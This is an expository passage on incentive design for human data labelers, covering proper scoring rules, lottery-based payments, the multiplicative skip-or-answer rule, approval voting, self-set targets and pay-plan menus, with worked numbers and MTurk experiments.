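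There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and all of them have the same structure. Each possible report fixes two payments, one for a right answer and one for a wrong one, so the average payment from that report is a straight-line function of the labeler's true confidence p. On a graph of the lines for every possible report, a truthful labeler under a proper rule is always on the highest line, so their average payment follows the upper edge of the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which means it is convex. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give this as the reason convexity is central to the subject.

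The construction also works in reverse. Take any curve G(p) that bends upwards everywhere, write G′ for its slope, and pay

G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) for a right answer, and
G(q) − qG′(q) for a wrong one.

These payments are the two ends of the straight line that touches the curve at q. The rest of the curve lies above that line, so anyone whose true confidence differs from q would earn less by reporting q. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule has this form. For the quadratic rule, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). When labelers are paid per correct answer on a two-answer question, the curve is a V. A labeler who is 55% sure and one who is 95% sure are on the same straight side of it, so the payment gives them no reason to report different numbers.

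### Small misstatements cost very little

Under the quadratic rule with a $1 maximum, a labeler who misstates their confidence by 20 points loses 4 cents on average. A 10-point misstatement costs 1 cent, and a 5-point one costs a quarter of a cent. Rounding 72% to 70% does no harm, but a labeler can also add 10 points to every report at little cost. If only one question in ten is gold, adding 10 points costs an average of a tenth of a cent per question, and the requester would have to pay ten times as much for each gold question to restore the original incentive.

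Changing the formula cannot fix this. The cost of a small error depends on how sharply the curve G bends at the labeler's true confidence. Because payments must stay between $0 and $1, the curve's slope can rise only from −1 to 1. The quadratic rule spreads that bend evenly, and Healy shows, as do Schlag and colleagues, that any other rule with the same payment range has weaker incentives somewhere. Under the cut-off logarithmic rule, for instance, a labeler who is 70% sure loses 3.3 cents by reporting 90%, compared with 4 cents under the quadratic rule.

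A requester can still decide where the incentive should be strongest. If the requester only needs to know whether a labeler is at least 80% sure, they can offer a choice between a guaranteed 80 cents and $1 for a right answer. This concentrates the whole incentive at that threshold and in effect pays people to skip questions they are less sure of.

Proper rules also differ in how much they encourage people to find out more before they answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies this with an expert who must predict a coin of unknown bias and can pay for practice flips first. Every proper rule leads the expert to report honestly, but the number of practice flips depends on the rule. A labeler's version of a practice flip is looking something up. If this raises their confidence from 50% to 90%, they can expect to gain 16 cents under the plain quadratic rule and 28 cents under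 the version with a bonus for right answers. Neither covers even a one-minute search for someone who could earn $45 an hour elsewhere, because that minute is worth 75 cents. A $1 score may be enough to make people report what they already believe, but not to make them do research.

### Labelers who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that labelers care only about their average earnings. Many people would accept a slightly lower average for a steadier payment, and the quadratic rule lets them do this, since a report of 50% pays 75 cents whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a labeler values each payment at its square root, so that $1 is worth only twice as much to them as 25 cents. If they are 90% sure, their best report is about 83%, and if they are 70% sure, it is about 65%. Because the labeler is being cautious about money, the requester would underestimate their confidence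 in the answer.

A requester who knew exactly how a labeler valued money could adjust for it by paying the amount whose value to the labeler equals the score (*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). In the square-root example, that means paying the square of the score. In practice, no requester knows how each labeler values money. Schlag and colleagues cite an experiment in which smaller stakes reduced the distortion, but paying less also weakens an already weak incentive. They also cite a proof that when the requester doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, no rule that pays a fixed sum for each report and outcome will make everyone truthful.

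The way round this is to pay in chances of winning a prize. If the only possible results are winning $1 and winning nothing, cautious and reckless people both want the highest chance of winning. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, turn the quadratic rule into such a lottery:

1. The labeler answers a question and reports confidence q.
2. The requester checks the answer and calculates the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong.
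3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The labeler wins the prize if the squared error is below the random number.

The chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error, the amount the quadratic rule would have paid in dollars. A labeler who reports 70% has a 91% chance of the prize if right and a 51% chance if wrong. If they really are 70% sure, their overall chance is 79%, and reporting 90% would reduce it to 75%.

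To see that honesty is best, the labeler must combine two kinds of uncertainty, doubt about the answer and the computer's random draw, into a single overall chance. The matching-probability method avoids this by asking for a direct comparison:

1. The labeler answers a question and states the chance q at which a lottery for the prize would be exactly as attractive as winning the prize if their answer is right.
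2. A computer draws a number r between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely.
3. If r is above q, the labeler gets a lottery with an r chance of the prize.
4. Otherwise, the labeler wins the prize if their answer is right.

Suppose a labeler is 70% sure but says 90%. This makes no difference unless r falls between 70% and 90%, which happens a fifth of the time. The labeler then has to rely on an answer with a 70% chance of being right, instead of a lottery with an average 80% chance of winning. Exaggerating lowers the labeler's overall chance of winning by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. Saying 50% lowers it by the same amount, because when r falls between 50% and 70%, the labeler gets a lottery that is worse than their own answer.

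Healy recommends presenting this as a list of 100 choices. In row 1, the labeler chooses between getting the prize if their answer is right and a lottery with a 1% chance of the prize. In row 2 the lottery has a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. The computer then picks one row at random and carries out the labeler's choice. A labeler who is 70% sure should choose the prize for a right answer up to about row 70 and the lottery after that. The method elicits honest reports as long as labelers choose the option they prefer in each row, which is a weaker assumption than the binarized rule needs.

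A truthful labeler's chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2, the same as the average payment under the quadratic rule with a bonus for right answers. The matching method therefore also discourages labelers from deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%. However, misstating confidence lowers a labeler's expected payment by only half as much as it does under the binarized rule with the same prize. This weaker incentive seems worth accepting when labelers write their own answers, provided they understand the procedure, which experiments would need to test.

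### Hedging across questions

Lotteries remove the effect of risk only when there is one prize. With several prizes, a cautious labeler can use one question to insure against losing on another. Suppose two gold questions depend on the same fact, such as whether a document writes the month or the day first, and a labeler is 70% sure it is the month. The requester offers a separate $1 prize for each question under the binarized rule. An honest labeler answers both as if the month came first, reports 70% twice and wins 1.58 prizes on average, but has an 8% chance of winning nothing. A cautious labeler can answer one question as if the month came first and the other as if the day did, and claim 100% confidence in both. One answer must be right and the other wrong, which guarantees exactly one prize. The requester therefore receives two claims of certainty from someone who is not certain of either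 answer.

Paying for one randomly chosen question removes the reason to hedge. If the computer picks one of the two questions after the labeler has finished, the hedger has a 50% chance of the prize and the honest labeler has a 79% chance. Only one report will count, so each has to be as good as possible by itself. The requester can keep the total prize money the same by replacing $1 prizes on each of 20 gold questions with a single $20 prize on one of them. Overstating confidence by 10 points on one question then costs the labeler as much on average as before.

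A separate cash bonus for right answers can cause the same trouble within a single question. A labeler who gets the bonus when right needs the confidence prize most when wrong, so a cautious one will understate their confidence to improve their chances of winning the prize if they are wrong. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when someone has a private stake in the outcome. The requester can avoid this problem by choosing at random whether to pay the bonus or the prize. Schlag and colleagues report that some people hedge when the opportunity is obvious, so these precautions are worth taking.

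### When confidence brings other rewards

Even a strictly proper rule fails if labelers expect to gain in some other way from sounding confident. Suppose the requester multiplies the quadratic score by s dollars, and each unit of claimed confidence, from 0 to 1, brings the labeler an extra gain of b dollars. The average total is then

s[1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²] + bq.

Raising q slightly changes this total at a rate of b − 2s(q − p). The labeler gains by raising the report until that rate reaches zero, which happens at

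q = p + b/(2s).

With s = $1 and b = $0.20, the best report is p + 0.10, so everyone overstates their confidence by 10 points, except that people who are more than 90% sure can only report 100%. The side benefit of stating an extra 10 points of confidence is then 2 cents per answer, or $20 over 1,000 answers. A labeler who thinks that confident people get more work could easily expect that much.

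Gold questions make the problem worse, because the labeler may benefit from sounding confident on every question but receives a score only on the gold ones. If one question in ten is gold, the effective value of s falls from $1 to 10 cents, and the formula gives an overstatement of 100 points. Every labeler then does best by claiming to be certain. To limit the overstatement to 1 point, the requester would have to offer up to $100 for each gold question. With the matching method, the same prize leads to twice the overstatement, because misstatements cost the labeler half as much.

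If every labeler had the same side benefit b, the requester could subtract 10 points from each report. But b depends on how much a person needs the work and how they think the requester uses the scores. Some people will report honestly no matter how much they could gain by doing otherwise, and subtracting 10 points would make them look less sure than they are.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes adjusting the payment to account for the side benefit. In its example, a weather forecaster's relative owns a banquet hall. If the forecast makes rain sound likely enough, the mayor will move a town ceremony indoors and the relative will get the booking. Boutilier chooses the payment so that it forms a proper scoring rule when added to whatever the expert gains from the decision. For the labeler, this means paying the usual score minus bq. The requester has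 to know b, but a rough estimate still helps. If the estimate is wrong by 5 cents and s is $1, reports will be off by 2.5 points. Boutilier derives similar limits on the error for the general case, and they are tighter when the combined payment curve bends more sharply.

Side benefits often begin only when a report reaches a cutoff. Suppose a labeler gains 4 cents whenever they report at least 80%, perhaps because the requester then sends them a better-paid question. With s = $1, anyone whose true confidence p is between 60% and 80% gains by claiming 80%, because the expected loss, (0.8 − p)², is less than 4 cents. People below 60% and above 80% still report truthfully, so the requester sees a cluster of reports at exactly 80% from people whose true confidence may be as low as 60%. Boutilier's analysis suggests making the payment curve bend most sharply around the cutoff, where a false report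 can change the decision.

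## Rewarding a truthful "I don't know"

Requesters mainly want labelers to skip a question when they would only be guessing, and often don't need an exact probability. An "I'm not sure" button lets labelers do this, but if a skipped question earns nothing, anyone with some chance of being right does better by guessing. If skipping pays too well, people can make money by skipping everything. Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule that handles both problems about as well as any rule can.

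### How double or nothing works

A labeler answers or skips N questions, each with one correct answer. As in the previous section, the labeler's bonus depends only on the G gold questions hidden among them and can't be negative. The requester chooses a threshold T. Labelers should answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below. The bonus starts at a small sum, and each gold question then multiplies it:

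- by 1/T for a right answer,
- by 1 for a skip,
- by 0 for a wrong answer.

For a perfect labeler to earn the maximum, the bonus has to start at the maximum times T^G. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is ½, there are three gold questions and the maximum is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × (½)³ = 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, but one wrong answer reduces it to zero. Someone who gets two right and skips the third earns 40 cents.

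To see why labelers should skip below T, suppose first that every question is gold. A labeler who answers with confidence p has a probability p of multiplying the bonus by 1/T and otherwise loses it all, so answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T. Shah and Zhou assume that a labeler's chances on different questions are independent, which makes the overall expectation

starting sum × the product of p/T over all the questions answered.

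A factor p/T is above 1 only when p is above T, so the labeler gets the largest product by answering every question with p above T and skipping the rest. If T is ½ and a labeler is 90%, 60% and 30% sure of three answers, the best plan is to answer the first two, for an expected 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents. Answering the third as well would reduce this to about 13 cents, and skipping the second would reduce it to 18.

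When only some questions are gold, the same plan is best for every set of G questions that might be gold, so it is also best on average. Labelers also do best by giving the answer they think is most likely correct, because p/T rises with p.

### Why the rule is unique

Many other payment rules would make labelers skip at the right threshold. Shah and Zhou narrow them down with a "no free lunch" condition, which requires the minimum payment for any labeler who answers one or more gold questions and gets them all wrong. Although this condition only restricts payment to labelers who get every answer wrong, it leads to the same rule, which takes away the whole bonus for a single error.

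The argument depends on what happens at the threshold. Someone who is exactly T sure must expect to earn the same by answering as by skipping. Shah and Zhou prove that this must be true for each combination of results on the other gold questions:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

With the minimum payment set to zero, the rest follows in three steps.

1. If a labeler answers one gold question wrongly and skips the others, no free lunch makes the payment zero.
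2. Now suppose the labeler also answers a second gold question. Skipping it would have paid zero, so the left side of the equation must be zero too. Payments can't be negative, so both a right and a wrong second answer must pay zero. Repeating this for the remaining questions shows that any wrong answer brings the payment to zero, however many others are right.
3. If there are no wrong answers so far, "pay if wrong" is zero in the equation. A right answer must therefore pay 1/T times as much as a skip, and the maximum payment determines the starting sum.

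The first step uses the condition only for a labeler who answers a single gold question. Frongillo and Kash, who give a shorter geometric proof, point out that the condition could apparently be weakened to cover only that case. They also credit Witkowski and colleagues with perhaps the first scheme, in 2013, that paid workers to skip questions they were unsure of.

### What guessers earn

A requester could instead add up separate payments for each gold question. With G gold questions and a maximum bonus of M, a right answer earns M/G, a skip earns T × M/G and a wrong answer earns nothing. Labelers still do best to answer only when their confidence is above T, but this scheme pays far more to people who contribute nothing. The table gives average bonuses for two-option questions when the threshold is 75% and the maximum is 80 cents.

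| Labeler | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule, 3 gold questions | Multiplicative rule, 10 gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 40 cents | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Skips every question | 60 cents | 34 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Answers everything and is 90% accurate | 72 cents | 58 cents | 28 cents |

Adding gold questions does not change these averages under the additive rule. Under the multiplicative rule, it nearly eliminates the guesser's pay but also cuts the skilled labeler's. With ten gold questions, raising the maximum to about $2.06 would restore the skilled labeler's average to 72 cents, and guessers would still average 0.2 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that, for a given maximum, no other rule with the right threshold pays as little to people who guess, skip everything, or mix the two.

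In the original example, where the threshold T is ½, someone who knows nothing averages 10 cents on two-option questions whether they guess or skip. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019) show in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* that spammers who care only about average earnings will answer everything if T is below ½ and skip everything if it is above. Their skips don't damage the data, so T should be above ½ for two-option questions.

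### Why ignorance must pay something

Paying 10 cents to a person who skips every question may seem wasteful, and a requester might prefer a stricter rule that pays only the minimum to anyone who gets no gold question right. Shah and Zhou prove that no such rule gives an ignorant labeler an incentive to skip everything.

If skipping every question pays nothing, some other set of results must pay something, or nobody would have a reason to answer. A labeler with any chance of achieving those results expects to earn more by trying than by skipping. Suppose the requester in the 80-cent example cuts the payment for three skips from 10 cents to zero, and a labeler is 25% sure of each answer. If all the questions are gold, answering one gives the labeler a 25% chance of 20 cents, or 5 cents on average, compared with nothing for skipping all three. The requester saves 5 cents on average but gets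 a label that is probably wrong.

The stricter condition can work only if every question is gold and every labeler is more than T sure of at least one answer. This exception is of little practical use, because nobody pays for labels they already have. However, the payment for skipping every gold question can be small. Since a wrong answer can't pay less than zero, the threshold equation means that a skip must pay at least T times as much as a right answer. Applied to each of the G gold questions, this means that skipping them all must pay at least the maximum times T^G, which is what the multiplicative rule pays.

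Paying for skips also leaves less money for labels. In *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016), Ding and Zhou ask when an "unsure" option is worth the cost, assuming that an "unsure" response costs as much as a label and that a majority vote decides each question. If labelers have an average accuracy of μ, the number of labelers needed for a reliable verdict is roughly proportional to 1/(2μ − 1)². If only labelers with an accuracy of at least T answer, and they make up a share η of all labelers, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/[η(2T − 1)²].

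Suppose a fifth of labelers are 75% accurate and the rest guess, so the average accuracy is 55%. The first expression is 100 and the second is 20, so an "unsure" option would save a lot of money. If the rest are instead 62.5% accurate, the average is 65%. The first expression falls to 11 while the second stays at 20, so the requester would do better to collect everyone's answers. These expressions come from upper bounds and leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide. They also assume that the people who choose to answer are the accurate ones.

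### Adding levels of confidence

Shah and Zhou extend the rule to several levels, such as "sure", "fairly sure" and "I don't know". Each level needs two thresholds. S is the confidence at which the level pays the same as a skip on average, and T is the confidence at which it pays the same as the level below. For the lowest level above a skip, S and T are equal.

Suppose the requester wants labelers to choose "fairly sure" from 50% and "sure" from 75%, and sets S for "sure" at 60%. A wrong answer marked "sure" multiplies the bonus by 0. For "sure" to match a skip at 60%, a right answer must multiply it by 1/0.6 = 5/3. Let r and w be the multipliers for right and wrong answers marked "fairly sure". They must satisfy two equations:

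At 50%, 0.5r + 0.5w = 1, which is the same as a skip. At 75%, 0.75r + 0.25w = 0.75 × 5/3 = 1.25, which is the same as "sure".

The solution is r = 3/2 and w = 1/2. The table shows the average multiplier for each choice.

| Labeler's confidence | Skip | "Fairly sure" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **1** | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 50% | **1** | **1** | 0.83 |
| 60% | 1 | **1.10** | 1 |
| 75% | 1 | **1.25** | **1.25** |
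| 90% | 1 | 1.40 | **1.50** |

At 60% confidence, "sure" pays the same as a skip, but "fairly sure" pays more than either, so workers have no reason to switch answers at that level. The 60% figure sets the size of the multipliers. If the requester lowered it to 55%, the reward for a right answer marked "sure" would rise to 1.82.

This version also has a matching uniqueness result, under a weaker form of no free lunch that requires the minimum payment only when a labeler marks every gold answer they give as "sure" and all of them are wrong. With three gold questions and an 80-cent maximum, the bonus starts at 80 × 0.6³ = 17.3 cents. A labeler who marks three wrong answers "fairly sure" keeps an eighth of that, or about 2 cents.

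### Tests on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tried the rules in nine tasks on MTurk in 2013. Workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of government, and transcribed license plates, two blurred texts and audio clips. Three groups of 35 workers did each task, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. One group received a fixed sum per correct gold answer, one had a skip option with the multiplicative rule, and one had the version with several confidence levels.

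On the questions workers chose to answer, the error rate was much lower under both new rules than under ordinary pay. In the version with several confidence levels, more confident answers were also more often right. Total spending was similar, and lower in most tasks, even though workers with perfect scores could earn more. In the flag task, the bonus for a perfect score was about 51 cents under the multiplicative rule and 32 cents under ordinary pay.

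People tend to skip hard questions, so a lower error rate among the answered ones is not very surprising. It is more useful to compare whether the requester gets better verdicts despite losing the skipped answers. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of three to eleven workers and took majority votes. In most cases the skip option led to fewer wrong verdicts, often half as many or fewer.

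This is good evidence for offering a skip option together with a penalty for errors, but it is little evidence about the formula. No group had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the button alone might have produced much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou warn that workers can't be expected to fully understand a rule they encounter for a few minutes, with a few dollars at most at stake. They would not expect moderate changes in the promised amounts to alter the results much. They think incentive compatibility matters once people have used a system long enough to look for ways to game it, and these experiments were too short to test that.

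### Objections to all-or-nothing pay

A skilled labeler can do good work and still get no bonus. With ten gold questions, someone who is 90% accurate and answers everything loses the bonus 65% of the time. Shah and Zhou argue that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. This is reasonable for small tasks, because with three gold questions per task, the same worker's total bonus over 100 tasks would typically be within about 6% of its average. But for an expert who does five long tasks a week, the weekly bonus would typically differ from its average by about 27%.

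Shah and Zhou also adjust the rule for risk-averse labelers, but the adjustment again requires knowing how they value money. The lottery method from the previous section avoids this requirement by using the final product as the probability of winning a prize. In the original example, three skips would give a one-in-eight chance of winning 80 cents. But a lottery makes earnings even less predictable.

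Some people also dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Geng and colleagues apply prospect theory, a psychological model of such behavior, to the multiplicative rule. They assume that labelers treat the current bonus as already theirs. If a loss feels β times as bad as an equal gain feels good, a labeler whose confidence is t will answer only when

t/(1 − t) > βT/(1 − T).

With β = 2.25, the average in the experiments Geng and colleagues cite, an intended threshold of 50% becomes 69% and one of 75% becomes 87%. Their model also includes distorted judgments of probability, which raise these to about 75% and over 90%. The requester would then lose many useful answers. A lower T could compensate, but they tested the model only in simulations, and labelers may not see missing a bonus they never received as a loss.

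Labelers can also lose the bonus through careless slips. A labeler who knows every answer but clicks the wrong button 2% of the time will lose it in 6% of tasks with three gold questions and 33% of tasks with twenty. The labeler should still answer, because 98% is well above any sensible threshold, so the incentive is correct even if the result feels unfair. *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes a second stage in which labelers see other people's answers and can correct their own. This would catch slips, but it would also make labelers' mistakes less independent, which would make a majority vote less reliable.

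The multiplicative rule assumes that questions are independent, and it can reward guessing when they aren't. Suppose every question in a batch depends on the same fact, and a labeler is 25% sure of it. In the 80-cent example, answering everything gives a 25% chance of earning 80 cents, or 20 cents on average, while skipping everything pays 10 cents. The labeler is therefore better off answering every question, despite being well below the 50% threshold. The additive rule doesn't have this weakness, because each question adds to the expected total separately. A requester who uses the multiplicative rule should choose questions that depend on different facts.

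The uniqueness proof means that any rule that forgives an error must either pay something to some people whose answers are all wrong or give up the correct threshold. The harsh rule makes sense for an open crowd with many spammers. For a small team of vetted experts, the additive rule looks better, since few will be guessing at random and a single mistake won't cost them the whole bonus.

### Letting labelers mark every possible answer

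A labeler who can't choose between two answers may still know that the other options are wrong, and that information is lost if they skip the question. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let labelers mark every option they think could be right. In their example, one person thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can choose only one option, they may answer "leopard" and "jaguar", but if they can mark two, both mark "cheetah".

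Here too, no payment rule can achieve the ideal, in which labelers mark every option they think could be correct and no others. To stop them from marking options they have ruled out, the rule must reduce their pay for each extra mark. But then a labeler who gives an option a one-in-a-million chance of being correct will also leave it out to avoid the reduction.

Shah and colleagues get round this by assuming that people don't hold such fine-grained beliefs, and that a labeler either rules an option out completely or gives it a probability above a known number ρ, which must be less than one divided by the number of options. The bonus starts at the maximum, and each option marked beyond the first on a gold question reduces what remains by the fraction ρ. If the right answer is unmarked on even one gold question, the bonus is zero. No other truthful rule pays as little to someone who marks every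 option. With three gold questions, four options each, ρ = 0.2 and a maximum of 80 cents, that person gets 80 × 0.8⁹, or about 11 cents.

The rule still works sensibly when people's beliefs are finer than this. Labelers do best to add options from most to least likely, as long as each new option's probability is more than ρ of the total they have marked, including its own. Suppose a labeler thinks an animal is a cheetah with probability 60%, a leopard with 25%, a jaguar with 10% and a lion with 5%.

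| Options marked | Chance the right answer is included | Share of bonus kept if it is | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Cheetah, leopard | 85% | 80% | **68%** |
| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 95% | 64% | 61% |
| All four | 100% | 51% | 51% |

The labeler should mark the first two. A requester who wants labelers to mark every option above a fixed probability, such as 20%, can use an additive score instead. It gives 1 point for including the right answer, subtracts 0.2 for each option marked, and adds a constant to keep payments from going below zero.

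The researchers tested approval voting on MTurk with languages, animals and textures, using more than 200 workers for each task. More than 40% of responses marked two or three options, so workers evidently used the freedom to mark more than one. Unlike the earlier nine experiments, these compared workers who marked options for a fixed bonus with workers who did so under the new rule. The number of options marked and the share of correct responses, taken together, differed significantly between the two groups in all three tasks. The test treated responses as independent even though each worker gave many, which exaggerates the certainty. It also shows only that the payment rule changed behavior. Shah and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the combined labels were more accurate.

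Approval voting adds nothing when a labeler compares only two model answers, because marking both amounts to skipping. It is more useful when there are many options, such as when a labeler has to find the first mistake in a ten-step solution and has narrowed it down to two steps.

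## Getting labelers to reveal overall skill through predictions and choice of pay plan

A requester deciding whom to hire wants to know how good each labeler is at the subject before any work begins. Paying for confidence in single answers doesn't help with this. Labelers can instead indicate their overall skill by predicting their score on a test or by choosing how their pay will depend on their results. Either way, the requester needs a test or gold questions to calculate their pay afterwards.

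A labeler's prediction can be useful even if everyone will take a test anyway. The requester gets it earlier, while still planning who will do what, and it may contain information that a short test lacks. On a 20-question test, a labeler whose true accuracy is 70% typically scores about 10 percentage points above or below that. Someone with years of experience in a field could know their own level more precisely than such a test would show, although the weak link between self-ratings and performance suggests that many people don't.

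### Why an accurate forecast isn't enough

Suppose a requester pays labelers $20 for perfectly forecasting their own scores on a 20-question test and deducts $1 for each question the forecast is off by. A labeler can forecast zero, answer every question wrong and collect the full $20. An honest labeler with 70% accuracy who forecasts 14 will be off by about 1.6 questions on average and earn about $18.40.

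Pay must therefore also rise with the score, and the reward for each right answer has to exceed the penalty for each question of forecasting error. Suppose the requester pays $1 per right answer and deducts $2 per question of error. A labeler who forecast 10 and then finds that they know 14 answers would earn $14 − $8 = $6 by giving all 14, but $10 by deliberately getting four of them wrong.

Swapping the two amounts removes the temptation to stop at the forecast. If the same labeler, who forecast 10, gets $2 per right answer and loses $1 for each question the forecast is off by, scoring 14 earns $28 − $4 = $24, while stopping at 10 earns only $20. Each extra right answer now adds at least $1, whatever the forecast was.

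### Targets that people set for themselves

The last rule is a special case of a bonus that the Soviet Union introduced for its enterprises in 1971. Managers had been understating what their factories could produce, because a low target was easier to meet. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, published in 1976, analyzed the reform, which let enterprises choose their own targets and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result. If t is the target and y is the result, the bonus is

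βt + α(y − t) if the result reaches the target, and
βt − γ(t − y) if it falls short,

where 0 < α < β < γ. The Soviet version also had a tentative target and bonus set by the planners, but these only add a constant. A promised unit earns β, an unpromised one earns the smaller amount α, and each missing unit costs γ, more than promising it earned.

Companies have the same problem with sales staff, who know their customers better than head office does. According to *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, perhaps the best-known solution is a scheme that Gonik used and described in a 1978 publication.

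Suppose α = $1, β = $2 and γ = $3 on the 20-question test. A labeler who predicts 14 and scores 14 earns 2 × 14 = $28. With the same score, they would earn 2 × 10 + 1 × 4 = $24 if they had predicted 10, and 2 × 18 − 3 × 4 = $24 if they had predicted 18. A labeler who knows their score in advance therefore earns the most by predicting it.

Most people don't know it exactly. To find the best target for them, consider raising the target from t to t + 1. If the score turns out to be above t, this gains β − α, because one more right answer now counts as promised. Otherwise it loses γ − β. Raising the target is worthwhile as long as

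P(score above t) × (β − α) > P(score at or below t) × (γ − β),

which rearranges to

P(score at or below t) < (β − α)/(γ − α).

The labeler should raise the target until the chance of scoring at or below it reaches (β − α)/(γ − α). Statisticians call this point a quantile. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, it is the 50% quantile, or median, so the labeler should name a score they are about as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The table shows what the labeler earns with different targets.

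| Target | Pay if the score is certain to be 14 | Average pay at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $24 | $23.95 |
| 12 | $26 | $25.63 |
| 14 | **$28** | **$26.39** |
| 16 | $26 | $25.70 |
| 18 | $24 | $23.98 |
| 20 | $22 | $22.00 |

Small misstatements again cost labelers little. A labeler with 70% accuracy loses only 69 cents on average by promising 16, and even promising 18 lowers their average pay by about 9%. Skill also affects pay more than self-knowledge does. The labeler who promises 18 still earns more on average than one with 60% accuracy who correctly promises 12 and earns about $22.27.

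The requester can choose which quantile to learn by setting the coefficients. If a shortfall would be very costly, lowering β to $1.50 gives the 25% quantile. The labeler with 70% accuracy then names 13, a target they will meet 77% of the time. Weitzman suggests setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortfall. The bonus can be negative. Someone who promises 20 and scores zero would owe $20, so a requester who can't fine people must add a $20 base payment.

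A target is harder to interpret when people can raise their results through extra effort. Weitzman notes that an enterprise heading for a shortfall may work harder to avoid the penalty, and that if the effort for each extra unit costs less than γ, that cost replaces γ in the formula. Suppose looking up an answer takes a labeler time and trouble they value at $2.50. The relevant quantile rises from 50% to 67%, and the labeler with 70% accuracy promises 15 instead of 14. If looking up an answer costs less than $2 (β), everyone does best to promise 20 and look up whatever they don't know. The requester would then learn nothing about unaided skill, as could happen if people can use a chatbot during the test.

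### Choosing between pay plans

Annotation contracts usually don't require labelers to predict anything. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common arrangement with a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a quality assessment, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes a similar contract. Such a bonus rewards good work, but the requester learns nothing from it about a labeler's skill until the assessment is done.

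A requester can learn about labelers' skill sooner by offering two bonuses with different pass marks. Suppose labelers can choose between $2 for scoring at least 12 out of 20 and $4 for scoring at least 16. Someone with 70% accuracy averages $1.77 from the easier bonus and $0.95 from the harder one, while someone with 85% accuracy averages $2.00 and $3.32. Each reveals something about their skill by choosing the bonus that pays them more on average. However, a labeler who has already reached the mark, or can no longer reach it, earns nothing more by answering carefully. Self-set targets don't have this drawback, because every right answer still adds to the pay.

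An employer can offer labelers a choice between 50 cents for every task and 80 cents for every correct answer. The second plan pays a labeler with accuracy p an average of 80p cents per task, so the two plans pay the same when 80p = 50, or p = 0.625. Labelers who expect to be right more often than that should choose the second plan.

Adding more plans gives a more precise estimate of each labeler's accuracy. In the next table, a middle plan pays 72.5 cents for a right answer and 22.5 cents for a wrong one, which makes it the best choice for labelers whose accuracy is between 55% and 75%.

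| True accuracy | 50 cents flat | Middle plan | 80 cents if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **50** | 47.5 | 40 |
| 60% | 50 | **52.5** | 48 |
| 70% | 50 | **57.5** | 56 |
| 80% | 50 | 62.5 | **64** |
| 90% | 50 | 67.5 | **72** |

If the menu had a plan for every possible accuracy, it would become a proper scoring rule like those for single answers. A short menu is easier to explain and doesn't require labelers to put a number on their own ability.

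Sakurai, Okimoto and colleagues (2013) designed menus of this kind in *Ability Grouping of Crowd Workers via Reward Discrimination*. Each plan corresponds to a range of confidence, and a worker expects to earn the most by choosing the plan whose range contains their true confidence. They also worked out how to choose plans so that a requester can reach a given accuracy with few workers, and ran an experiment on MTurk.

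Oka, Okimoto and colleagues (2013), in *A Pricing mechanism for task quality-control in crowdsourcing*, extended the idea to questions with three options. A worker can name one option or two, and can choose a high-confidence or low-confidence plan for either. In their example, the plans pay these amounts:

| Plan | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One option, high confidence | 14 | 0 |
| One option, low confidence | 12 | 4 |
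| Two options, high confidence | 10 | 1 |
| Two options, low confidence | 8 | 7 |

A requester would like the choice between the first two plans to depend only on how sure a worker is of their best option, and the choice between the last two only on how sure they are of their best pair. Oka and colleagues prove that no set of payments achieves this. Suppose two workers are each 70% sure of their best option. One splits the remaining 30% into 20% and 10%, and earns the most by naming one option with high confidence, for an average of 9.8. The other puts the whole 30% on a second option, and earns the most by naming both, for a guaranteed 10. They choose different plans despite being equally sure of their best option, so the requester has to interpret a worker's plan as reflecting their confidence in all three options.

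These payments are also generous to workers who know nothing, who can name two options with low confidence and earn 7.67 on average, more than half of what a perfect worker earns. Oka and colleagues did not test the proposal in an experiment and left a trial on MTurk for later.

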